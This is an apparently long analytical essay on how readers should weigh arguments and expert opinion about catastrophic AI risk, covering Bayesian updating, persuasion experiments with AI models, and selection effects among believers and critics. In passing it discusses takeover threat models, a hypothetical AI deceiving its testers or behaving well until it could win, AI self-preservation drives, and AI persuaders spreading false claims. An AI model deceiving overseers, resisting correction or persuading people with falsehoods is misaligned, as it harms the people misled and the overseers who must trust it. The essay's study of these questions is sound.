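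*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, a short reply by dkl9 (2023), defends giving some weight to a hired arguer's case. Making a convincing case for something false is hard, dkl9 argues, and anyone who usually finds it easy is "convinced by the wrong things". A convincing case therefore shows that a person of the arguer's ability could make one, which is more often possible for true claims. This holds for a discerning reader, whose likelihood ratio of 1.5 is above 1. For a reader whom a false argument convinces 40% of the time, the best of ten attempts would almost always succeed whether or not the claim was true, so her ratio would be 1.006 and the case would give her practically no evidence.

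Filtered evidence can also lower a listener's credence in the conclusion it is meant to support. A commenter on the sequel, who signs as g, recommends comparing the arguer's case with the one someone of his ability would have made if the evidence were evenly balanced. The listener should raise her credence if the actual case is better and lower it if it is worse. Yudkowsky adds that her credence should rise with every point the arguer makes and drop sharply when he says "therefore", because she then knows that he has no more points to make.

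In both essays Yudkowsky warns against using any of this to dismiss opponents. If even the cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. Someone who already knows a subject knows her own side's best points, so a hostile argument gives her no reason to assume that there are further good points she hasn't heard. She should be most suspicious when the subject is new to her and she has heard only one side. Courts deal with this by hearing two opponents, each with a motive to bring out what the other omits. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as a curious inquirer when a question has two possible answers, but less well when it has many. The question of AI risk has several, and someone who heard only a debate between Yudkowsky and LeCun might never learn of Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

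### Experiments on persuasion and accuracy

Nobody has measured how often false arguments about AI risk convince people, but several recent experiments have measured something fairly similar on other subjects. In these experiments AI systems make the arguments, partly because researchers can instruct the same system to argue either side.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Their first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be chance. A fact-check classed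 91% of the theories as false, but participants rated the arguments for the theories as somewhat stronger than the arguments against them. On average, then, these participants were close to the top row of the table, where being convinced by an argument is no evidence that its conclusion is true.

Very large changes of mind were more informative. Among people who heard the case against a theory, 16% changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. If only a shift of that size counts as being convinced, and the case against is nearly always the true one, the likelihood ratio is about 0.16/0.07, or 2.3. That would raise a reader's credence from 5% to 11%.

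The results changed when the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The case against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but the case for one now raised it by only 4.6. Under this instruction, GPT-4o was roughly like Yudkowsky's arguer, who may select facts but not invent them, although about 6% of its claims for the theories were still false. Selection alone can therefore mislead people, but much less than selection combined with invention. The best-known people on each side of the AI dispute have opponents eager to catch them in a falsehood, so readers should probably worry more about omissions than falsehoods.

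Two large studies of political persuasion examined what makes an arguer convincing. They measured the accuracy of the supporting claims, not the truth of the conclusions, because fact-checkers can't settle questions such as whether a tax should rise. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, while a control group had no conversation. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, the most of any strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals.

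The team then checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and about 12.5 points less accurate.

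It seems more likely that people were persuaded by the number of claims than by the falsehoods among them, and that a model making a great many claims gets more of them wrong. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate and it persuaded people no better.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found the same pattern among human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In one experiment, the AI faced 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as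 much as professional fundraisers did.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Listeners barely noticed false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with their sense that he had lied or made things up.

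Anyone impressed by the amount of evidence in a long book or podcast about AI should discount that impression heavily, whichever side produced the work. They would learn more by checking five claims picked at random. They could also wait, because the effect of persuasion can fade. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

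Experience with an adviser does not necessarily make people better judges of its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions with known answers, mostly in physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. In the experiments where participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful AI later persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of bad advice did not make the adviser less persuasive. Arguing for the true answer helped only when participants had initially been very confident. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy hard thinking resisted best.

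These were mostly short conversations with strangers, and someone who spends months reading both sides of the AI dispute may well do better. But like the participants who got no feedback, she won't find out whether the arguments that convinced her were right. If she uses a chatbot to explain the dispute, the company behind it can also decide which positions it will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, and that company has a stake in the dispute.

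### Estimating one's own rate

A reader can repeat Alexander's test deliberately. She collects theories that exclude one another, in a field she knows about as well as AI, and counts how many convince her before she reads any replies. At most one can be true, so nearly all the theories that convince her are false. To estimate how often false arguments convince her, she can use a common rule of thumb for small samples, which adds one to the number that convinced her and two to the number she read. If three out of ten false theories convince her, her estimated rate is 4/12, or 33%. If none does, it is 1/12, or 8%. If we assume that true arguments convince her 80% of the time, being convinced by the core argument should raise her credence from 5% to 11% in the first case and to 34% in the second.

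Crank theories become famous because they are unusually persuasive, so this test exaggerates how gullible she is about everyday arguments. It is a better guide to how she reacts to the core argument, because that argument has also outlasted many competitors.

Old predictions of catastrophe are closer in subject. During the Cold War, Bertrand Russell argued that nuclear weapons left three possible futures: the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. Decades later, none of them has happened. A reader can ask whether she would have spotted the missing possibility, a long and nervous peace between armed states. The test is a little unfair to people who predict doom, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to study it.

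She should also read the best reply she can find before she settles on a probability. Suppose the core argument has doubled her odds, taking her from 5% to 9.5%. She then reads a rebuttal of a kind that convinces her 80% of the time when the danger is not real and 40% of the time when it is. If it convinces her, her odds halve and she is back at 5%. If it doesn't, her odds rise by a factor of 0.6/0.2, or 3, and she reaches 24%. The order in which she reads the two should make no difference. If she always sides with whatever she read last, as the young Alexander did, arguments probably convince her about equally often whether or not their conclusions are true, and none of the books should have moved her.

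Finally, she can count the steps that she is unable to check. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong. Suppose that an argument has five steps, that exactly one is wrong and that it could equally well be any of them. A flaw in a step she can check reduces her chance of being convinced to 10%, while a flaw in a step she can't check leaves it at 80%. If she can check four of the five, her rate for false arguments is

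0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24

and being convinced takes her from 5% to 15%. If she can check only one, the rate is 0.66 and she ends at 6%. In the core argument, instrumental convergence is a step she can check, but she can check much less about lasting goals or future capabilities. On those points, being convinced tells her little more than that the author writes well.

The same applies to the critics' arguments. LeCun's remark that the urge to dominate is biological is short and satisfying, but it would probably sound just as good if AI were dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's history of the electric dynamo is accurate as far as a reader can tell, but she can't check the step from dynamos to AI. Suppose her credence that the danger is large is 30%, and that a historical parallel of this kind would convince her 80% of the time if the danger were small and 60% of the time if it were large.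 Finding it convincing should then lower her credence only to 24%. Readers also tend to accept reassuring arguments more easily. Someone who habitually rejects whatever sounds weird will dismiss the claim that machines may take control but accept even a poor argument that everything will carry on much as before.

### When the case does not convince

Some people finish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unmoved and say that the evidence isn't convincing. That is a judgement about the book. If they think catastrophe is unlikely, it is usually mainly because they thought so before they read it, and they would have to defend that earlier credence.

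An unconvincing case counts against its conclusion only if a better case would probably exist were the conclusion true. When an argument fails to convince her, a reader should multiply her odds by

(1 − P(K | C)) / (1 − P(K | not-C))

Suppose a reader gives a claim 5% credence and then hears a bad argument for it. If the chance of a convincing argument is 80% when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, the bad argument multiplies her odds by 0.2/0.9, and her credence falls to 1.2%. If both rates are 80%, it stays at 5%. Her credence also hardly moves when a convincing argument is unlikely either way. In 1500 nobody could have made a good case that Jupiter has moons, because nobody had a telescope. If the rates were 5% and 1%, hearing a bad argument for the moons should have lowered a credence of 5% only to 4.8%.

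Whether the behaviour of today's AI systems counts against an argument for AI risk depends on what that version of the argument predicts. Someone who expected systems this capable to be openly hostile to everyone should now be less confident, because most of them are not. Good behaviour counts less against the view that a dangerous system would behave well until it could win, but someone who holds that view can't then treat every alarming incident as strong confirmation. Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about AI risk, once heard a worried colleague say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. Carlsmith commented that this is "not how it works". If seeing bad behaviour would raise a person's credence in catastrophe, not seeing it has to lower that credence, even if only slightly.

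### Updating on what one expects to learn

Carlsmith's *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023) is about people, himself included, who become more worried each time a better AI appears, even though they knew better ones were coming. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried the new ones he was still surprised at a gut level, if not intellectually.

His main example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Imagine a woman who is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Her credence today should therefore be

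0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

But the machine is far off and abstract, so today she guesses 20% for the first case, which gives a total of only 18%. If she can foresee that meeting the machine would move her to 50%, she should use 50% now.

Carlsmith allows that beliefs can move in a predictable direction. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election expects tomorrow's newspaper to raise that to 100%, and the small chance of a fall to zero balances the likely small rise. Her present credence must equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities. This limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. If there is a chance q that a credence c will grow to x times its size, the average is at least q × x × c. It must also equal c, so q can be at most 1/x. A person at 1% should think it no more than 10% likely that she will ever reach 10%.

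The limit is awkward for people who say they will worry once the argument has appeared in a leading scientific journal. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise their credence in doom to 1%, their credence should already be at least 0.1%. The limit is just as awkward for people who feel certain of doom. Anyone whose credence is 99.99% has to believe there is at most a 1% chance that future evidence will lower it to 99%.

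Carlsmith noticed that he had made the same mistake. In a 2021 report he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would by then build AI better than them at science, strategy and persuasion at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. He was therefore predicting that, when faced with such machines, he would be 92% sure they would not cause a catastrophe. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

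Some people can reasonably expect their worry to grow. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign, and the risk will rise to 10%. A critic who thinks that very capable AI is likely but probably harmless is in a similar position. He can expect to grow somewhat more worried as the technology arrives, but if his estimate of the risk jumps to 50%, he needs to explain what surprised him.

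It is hard to know which future reactions to trust. A woman with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't adopt that estimate beforehand. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but the shock of meeting an impressive machine can mislead people just as a persuasive book can. Narayanan and Kapoor, like the people who fear AI, expect it to keep getting more capable, so a fluent and brilliant GPT-6 would roughly match both sides' predictions and should do little to decide between them. Evidence that a system had deceived its testers and that its makers couldn't train it to stop would do more, because it would be less likely if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that engineers have the advantage.

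This method is useful to a reader who has given up on judging arguments. She can ask what events would change her mind, how likely they are and what she would believe afterwards. Suppose her credence is 5%, but she thinks there is an even chance that within ten years an AI will cause many deaths against its makers' wishes, and that her credence would then rise to 20%. Her credence today should be at least half of 20%, or 10%. To be consistent, she has to raise the 5% or revise one of the other two figures.

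Carlsmith adds that people shouldn't let such calculations stop them from correcting a plain mistake. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, a figure he later called too generous. If someone with a number like that sees something that makes 20% seem right, the rule implies that he should have thought such a jump almost impossible. Carlsmith advises him to say "oops" and move to 20%, rather than settle on a lower figure to look consistent, because the most likely explanation is that the old number was wrong.

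## What agreement among people who have studied the arguments shows

A reader who distrusts her own reaction to the arguments for AI risk can ask what people who have studied them thoroughly think. The economist Philip Trammell disputes the inference that, if most of these people believe the case, their agreement is better evidence than the opinions of people who have heard only the outline. In his essay *But Have They Engaged With the Arguments?*, whose main passage Noosphere89 reposted in 2025, he argues that most people who know a case well may believe it even if it is false, because those who found it weak stopped reading.

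### How doubters drop out

Trammell considers someone who comes across an unusual claim, such as that Sikhism is true or that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money. She hears a first round of arguments and drops the question if they seem weak. If they seem strong enough, she tells the person promoting the claim what still bothers her, and that person answers with a second round. This can go on for several rounds. Trammell assumes that how strong an argument seems to someone is its true strength plus a random error that averages zero. People who overrate the first round are therefore more likely to hear the second than people who underrate it.

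Suppose 1,000 people start hearing a five-step argument, and at each step 70% of those still listening accept it and the rest leave.

| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 |

Of the 240 people who hear the last step, 168 accept it and so believe the claim. They are 70% of the people who hear the whole case, but only 17% of those who started. Believers and critics can therefore both truthfully claim a majority, believers among the people who heard the whole case and critics among everyone who looked into it.

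The believers will also feel that they can answer everybody. Each of the 832 people who left rejected a step that most people who heard it accepted, so each leaver's objection looks like a minority view among those who know the material. The critics of AI risk fit this pattern fairly well. LeCun leaves near the beginning, because he expects progress to be gradual, while Narayanan and Kapoor leave later, over whether capable systems will gain power. Most of a believer's well-read friends could disagree with each critic, even if the critics together outnumber her friends. We would expect the critics to disagree about what is wrong if people left a long argument at random points, though their disagreement may look like confusion to her. We would also expect it if the argument were sound and each critic had made a different mistake.

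Siding with the majority at every step can also mislead a reader. If she is 70% sure of each of five independent steps, she should be only 17% sure of the conclusion. The steps of the core argument are not fully independent, so the figure for that argument would be higher, but still below 70%.

So far everyone in the example has been equally easy to convince. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 accept 90% of the steps they hear and the other half accept 50%. At the first step 70% accept, as before. By the fifth step, people from the more easily convinced half make up 91% of the remaining audience, and 87% of that audience accepts. The acceptance rate rises with each step, although the later steps are no better than the earlier ones.

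### What the count can still show

The number of believers still carries some information if true claims do better than false ones. Suppose 80% of listeners accept each step in the case for a true claim, compared with 70% for a false one. After five steps, 33% of those who started on the true claim believe it, and 17% of those who started on the false one. The ratio is

0.8⁵ / 0.7⁵ ≈ 2

Among people who reached the last step, the ratio is only

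0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14

Suppose a reader at even odds learns that one person ended up believing. If that person was picked at random from everyone who started reading, the reader should therefore move to 66%. If the person was picked from those who read most deeply, the reader should move only to 53%.

If the deep readers had judged independently, she could multiply by 1.14 once for each one who agrees. But that figure assumes that 80% of deep readers agree with true claims and 70% with false ones, and nobody knows these rates to within ten percentage points. A gifted writer might raise agreement with a false claim from 70% to 80% through persuasive writing alone.

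Among people who have studied most of the argument, disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement. When someone hears the fifth step and rejects it, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, which is enough to cancel the evidence from three people who accept it. A believer who wants to learn from her best-read colleagues should therefore pay particular attention to the few who accepted the earlier steps but rejected one near the end.

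People who start studying the arguments are the hardest to count. A publisher, for example, knows how many copies of a book it has sold, but not how many buyers stopped reading partway through.

Real people do not read in such an orderly way. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the repost, suggested that they sample all the arguments at different rates and get fed up with the whole subject rather than with one step. He thought this made little difference, which seems right, because the people who have read the most will still usually be those who liked what they read.

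### Reading the critics instead of counting them

Raymond Arnold, who had grown more worried as he read critics' replies, objected that this way of treating critics suits someone who knows nothing about the subject and only wants to know whom to defer to. An informed reader can look at what the critics wrote. Arnold is right that the filter affects who remains but doesn't change what they wrote, so a flaw in step four of an argument is still a flaw regardless of how many people left at step one.

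Noosphere89's claim that selection leaves arguments able to supply very little evidence is too sweeping when a reader can check the steps herself. But selection can affect even someone who reads every critic, as the table shows. In the example, 300 people leave at the first step and 72 at the last. If one in a hundred of them writes down an objection, there will be about three essays against the first step and perhaps none against the last. Arnold could read everything in print and still miss the best objection to a late step, because the person who would have thought of it had already left at an earlier step.

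An off-putting opening makes this worse. In remarks that Noosphere89 copied into the discussion, a writer called 1a3orn compared such an opening to an advance-fee scam, in which a swindler promises a fortune in return for a small payment. He cited a paper called *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* The implausible story drives suspicious people away at once, so the swindler spends his time only on those likely to pay. In the same way, a movement with a bad argument near the start will hear fewer objections to its later arguments. If only 20% of the 1,000 accept the first step and nothing else changes, 69 people hear the fifth step and 21 of them reject it, down from 72. The share who accept it remains 70%.

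Bad manners can also drive critics away. 1a3orn pointed out that fewer people bother to read an abrasive leader, and his followers can then be impressed that nobody has refuted him. Noosphere89 had assumed that everyone involved was sincerely looking for the truth, and 1a3orn agreed that nobody need intend this effect, because belief systems that drive away their likely critics survive better, whatever their members want. Noosphere89 concluded that politeness is useful to people who want to find their own mistakes.

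The comparison with fraud doesn't show that the core argument is false, since true claims can also sound absurd and have rude defenders. The comparison also applies to the critics. When Pinker calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", some of the people best able to find a mistake in his letter will stop reading it.

Believers have another explanation for why so few people agree with them. In some fields a handful of people do most of the important work, and a small group may be right about something that almost nobody else can follow. Noosphere89 thinks it is very difficult to tell such a group from one that has filtered out its doubters. He quotes a speaker who expects ability to matter less in machine learning than in theoretical physics or pure mathematics, because machine learning has depended heavily on experiment and engineering. If so, the explanation is weaker for AI than for general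 relativity, and weaker still for instrumental convergence, which anyone can follow in a few minutes.

### Critics who never appear

Some critics have not been heard in the dispute. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, gave a talk to effective altruists called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018). He said that many people had dismissed the published case for catastrophic accidents, but hardly any sceptical expert had written out, point by point, where it went wrong. There was also little published material to criticise, mainly Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays and a few shorter pieces.

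Garfinkel's explanation was that sceptical AI researchers would not take the time to read everything and reply, while other sceptics were afraid of sounding ignorant and did not want to become experts. He also said that many AI researchers, perhaps most, found the concerns implausible when they came across a summary. These researchers did not study the arguments further, and he thought the community should take that seriously.

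*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a reply on LessWrong, says "We have no good critics." Researchers such as Ng and LeCun thought the arguments so obviously wrong that engaging further was not worth their time. The discussion also mentioned Holden Karnofsky, a former critic. In 2016 he announced that he had come to take AI risk more seriously, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy changed its position with him. His change of mind is evidence for the case for AI risk, since he began as a sceptic, but it also left one fewer careful critic. Anyone who surveyed the remaining critics in 2018 might have concluded that sceptics were uninformed.

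A shortage of published critics may be little evidence that the case for AI risk is sound. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 able researchers examine the case. If it is sound, 60 accept it and 40 don't, and one in twenty of those 40 publishes a criticism. If it is unsound, 20 accept it and 80 don't, but the mistake seems so plain to those 80 that only one in forty publishes a criticism. Two critics publish either way, so the number of critics has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for or against the case.

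One commenter on the LessWrong reply asked when the lack of knowledgeable critics should count as substantial evidence for a position. Another answered that it depends on how many people would have noticed a mistake and said so. The lack of good objections to 2 + 2 = 4 is strong evidence for it, because people use it every day. A lack of objections is much weaker evidence for a claim that few people have heard of or care about. In 2018 the case for AI risk was closer to that kind of claim. It is now famous, so a lack of objections would be stronger evidence, but critics now voice their objections.

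Believers' standards for a good critic can also reduce the number of critics who qualify. One participant wanted critics who knew the arguments in *Superintelligence*, expected to defend or revise their criticism over the years, and showed they were serious about solving the problem. The first two requirements are reasonable, but the third is harder to meet for someone who denies that there is a problem to solve. The same participant thought the best criticism from inside the field came from people who roughly accepted the arguments in *Superintelligence* but disagreed a lot about the particulars. These critics know the material well, but they are also people who were not put off by the early steps of the arguments.

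The discussion offered a small example of the obstacles. A sceptic with a doctorate in semiconductors, who worked on machine learning at Netflix, volunteered to help. Someone replied with the requirements for a serious critic, but said they were not judging him. Another writer with sceptical views said it was frustratingly hard to get anyone to criticise his work. The person who answered admitted they had read little of it, then looked up his last essay and found their own old comment apologising for not having commented more.

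Someone in the discussion argued that there are several separate routes to catastrophe, so anybody who looks in detail will probably find at least one convincing. That may be a reason to worry, but it also makes agreement less informative. Suppose three independent arguments for a claim each convince 30% of people if the claim is false and 40% if it is true. Then 66% of people will find at least one convincing if the claim is false, and 78% if it is true. The likelihood ratio from one person's agreement is therefore 1.19, compared with 1.33 if there were only one argument.

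### The scrutiny that followed

Garfinkel raised his own objections to the standard stories about AI risk in 2018. In those stories, one system makes a massive leap in ability and then receives a simple goal, whereas researchers usually train a system towards a goal while it is still becoming capable. The stories also emphasised how hard it is to state human preferences exactly, but machine learning had already produced systems that recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can specify exactly either. He called none of these objections decisive and remained fairly optimistic about AI safety as a field to work in. Language models have since provided evidence for his view of how much a machine can grasp without exact instructions. That evidence does not rebut Hinton's point that a system may understand what people want and still pursue something else.

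Ben Garfinkel no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling by 2020, when Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published a long interview with him, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. In one of his slides, he warned that people who had only recently noticed the problems in old arguments should worry about how well they could judge new ones. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objected that he and others there had already noticed many of these problems. Garfinkel agreed in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, and named Robin Hanson and Katja Grace as having written good critiques more than a decade earlier.

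This makes the episode more troubling for anyone who relies on agreement among the well-read. The community that knew the arguments best took years to absorb objections that already existed. Garfinkel thought that a 2018 post by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had done much to persuade people not to expect a sudden leap, but saw no clear reason why somebody could not have written it in the mid-2000s. He remembered when the risk seemed very high and people wondered whether they had time to finish a doctorate before human-level AI arrived. Views had since softened without much new evidence. He inferred that either the old views or the new ones must have been mistaken, and suspected that people had deferred to one another too much.

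Another participant disputed his memory, saying that few individuals had changed their minds in any major way and that the average view had moved because younger people with different views had arrived. This participant had shared an office for months with colleagues whose views seemed badly wrong, and had never discussed those views. But the participant also said there had been too much deference. People had pored over cryptic third-hand remarks, and for a while a rumour went round that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", although nobody was sure who they were or how short their timelines were.

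If that is right, a field's average opinion can change through recruitment alone. Rohin Shah, one of the younger researchers, added that people's opinions had influenced which branch of the field they joined. He suspected that he, Christiano and others had taken up machine-learning approaches because they already disagreed with Yudkowsky's institute. A later poll of researchers using those approaches would show agreement partly because people who already shared that opinion had chosen them.

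Garfinkel also warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. The LessWrong reply to his talk accepted the point and gave the example of Yudkowsky's institute, whose case had come to rely more on the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own, and on evidence that AI systems learn flawed versions of human concepts. New reasons may be better than old ones, and deep learning gave people good cause to revise theirs. A reader can ask whether anyone's credence fell when an old argument failed. If the argument had raised their credence, its failure should have lowered it, at least until a new argument made up the difference.

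Scrutiny of the arguments about AI risk is no longer scarce. Somebody answered Garfinkel's interview with 80 minutes of video, according to *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*. Garfinkel also reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* lists both the review and the report. The philosopher David Thorstad has written several critical papers, including "Against the singularity hypothesis", which is listed in the notes to the podcast episode *David Thorstad Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*. Swoboda and colleagues have examined the critics' arguments premise by premise, and Narayanan and Kapoor have offered a full alternative. Believers in AI risk can therefore no longer say that nobody has tried to refute the case for it. But these writers all chose to write about the subject, so their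 numbers don't show what a typical able person would conclude after reading everything.

### Choosing the readers first

Trammell imagines people chosen at random and forced to hear out all the arguments, which suggests a remedy. Organisers could draw 100 names from a list of computer scientists or philosophers before knowing what any of them thinks about AI risk. They would pay each person the same, whatever she concluded, to read the best work on both sides to the end, and would report how many refused or gave up. On the earlier figures, about 33 of the 100 would end up believing a claim if it were true, and about 17 if it were false. Judging the claim true if more than 25 believed it would give the wrong answer less than one time in twenty.

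That assumes the organisers know how often such readers accept true claims and how often they accept false ones. They could estimate this by giving other readers equally long and skilful cases for claims already known to be true or false. Some projects have paid forecasters to study the case for AI risk, which removes part of the filter, although forecasters are an unusual group.

The three Turing Award winners are close to being readers chosen in advance, because the committee did not pick them for their opinions about extinction. If all three have considered the case properly, the same figures give their two acceptances and one refusal a combined likelihood ratio of about 3, well above what agreement among three of the deepest readers could give. But the sample is tiny, Hinton and Bengio may have influenced each other, and their disagreement with LeCun is famous partly because it makes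 a good story.

Paying reviewers and keeping them anonymous would deal with the obstacles Garfinkel described. A fee makes it worth a busy researcher's time to read past the first chapter, and anonymity protects an outsider who fears looking foolish. The choice of reviewers matters more than the fee. If an organisation that fears AI picks them, it may pick people it already finds thoughtful, and those people may hope for more work from it. A body with no stake in the answer could choose reviewers from names both sides put forward, and publish the list of everyone it asked.

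Anyone who runs a course or reading group on AI risk could record who left after each session and ask them which claim they had stopped believing, or whether they had just been busy. If 1,000 people enrolled and 240 finished, the organisers could report both numbers next to the share of finishers who are worried. If half of those who left did so at the same step in the argument, believers would know which step to defend. A reader without such a record can ask an enthusiast how many friends he has tried to convince and what happened with those he didn't.

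The record should include dates. Someone who left the argument at step 1 in 2015 because computers could not hold a conversation had a reasonable objection then, but it no longer applies. If she still counts herself a sceptic, nobody knows what she would think of steps 2 to 5, because she has never heard them.

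## Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Anyone who wants to pay 100 able people to read both sides of the dispute over AI risk must first decide which group to draw them from. Computer scientists who train models know what present systems can do. Philosophers may be quicker to find a bad step in an abstract argument, and economic historians know how long earlier inventions took to spread. The professions might reach different verdicts, and each could call its own the experts' view.

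The core argument needs different knowledge at different points.

| Claim | Knowledge that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Very capable systems are coming | Machine learning, forecasting, the economics of technology |
| Some will have goals that nobody intended | Machine learning, safety experiments |
| They will seek resources and resist correction | Decision theory, philosophy, safety experiments |
| People would lose the contest | Computer security, biology, military and economic history |

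Nobody is an expert on every row of the table. Hinton has spent his career on the first two rows. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes an interview in which he went outside them, warning that AI could design "very nasty viruses". LeCun also goes outside them when he says the urge to dominate is biological. Pinker has studied human motives for decades but has never built a language model. Forecasters have practice in putting numbers on uncertain events, but they usually know less about each row than its specialists.

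### Experts outside their field

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines an epistemic trespasser as someone who is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where he lacks competence. On this account, an expert needs enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An expert doesn't have to be right, since Newton was an expert on the physics of his day although many of his views were mistaken.

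Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, is Ballantyne's leading example of a trespasser. Pauling claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Researchers tested these claims and found no such benefits, and Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud.

Pauling's case is easy because medicine has clear borders. Ballantyne is more interested in what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Explaining the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A specialist in one of these can overstep their expertise without noticing, because the question also belongs to their field.

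No single field can answer the question of AI risk, so people on both sides can be accused of trespassing outside their own field. Bostrom, a philosopher, and Yudkowsky, who works outside academia, make claims about what training does to a neural network, and so does Pinker. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, but much of their case for gradual change comes from the history of electric power.

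Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, not to their investigating those questions. He thinks people should be much less sure of their answers to many important questions. A trespasser can also learn what he is missing. When scientists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele studied enough of their work to judge what it showed. A reader can ask whether a psychologist who dismisses AI risk, or a philosopher who fears it, has made a similar effort with machine learning.

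Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define a field's borders. AI safety researchers work on the questions closest to the core argument, but many of them took up the subject because they already thought the danger was real. Most critics are trespassers if these researchers set the borders, whereas Bostrom is one if professors of machine learning do.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that outsiders must also know how and to whom to defer, and must take specialists' opinions and how their debates are structured very seriously. This is a more useful test than job titles. Critics who think the worry is about robots that hate people don't understand the debate, and neither do believers who have never asked an economist what slows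 down a new technology.

People can spot some mistakes in a field without being experts in it. Ballantyne notes that Socrates could catch the politicians and craftsmen of Athens contradicting themselves without knowing their work. Similarly, a reader with no training in computer science can object when an author's argument requires AI to be feeble in one chapter and all-powerful in the next.

### What AI researchers know of the argument

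Field (2025) measured how much of the safety literature AI experts had come across in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

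Respondents said how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They then rated nine statements that Field had developed from 42 interviews in which AI experts responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. Finally, they read a short passage and rated the statements again. Their answers before the reading were as follows.

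| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
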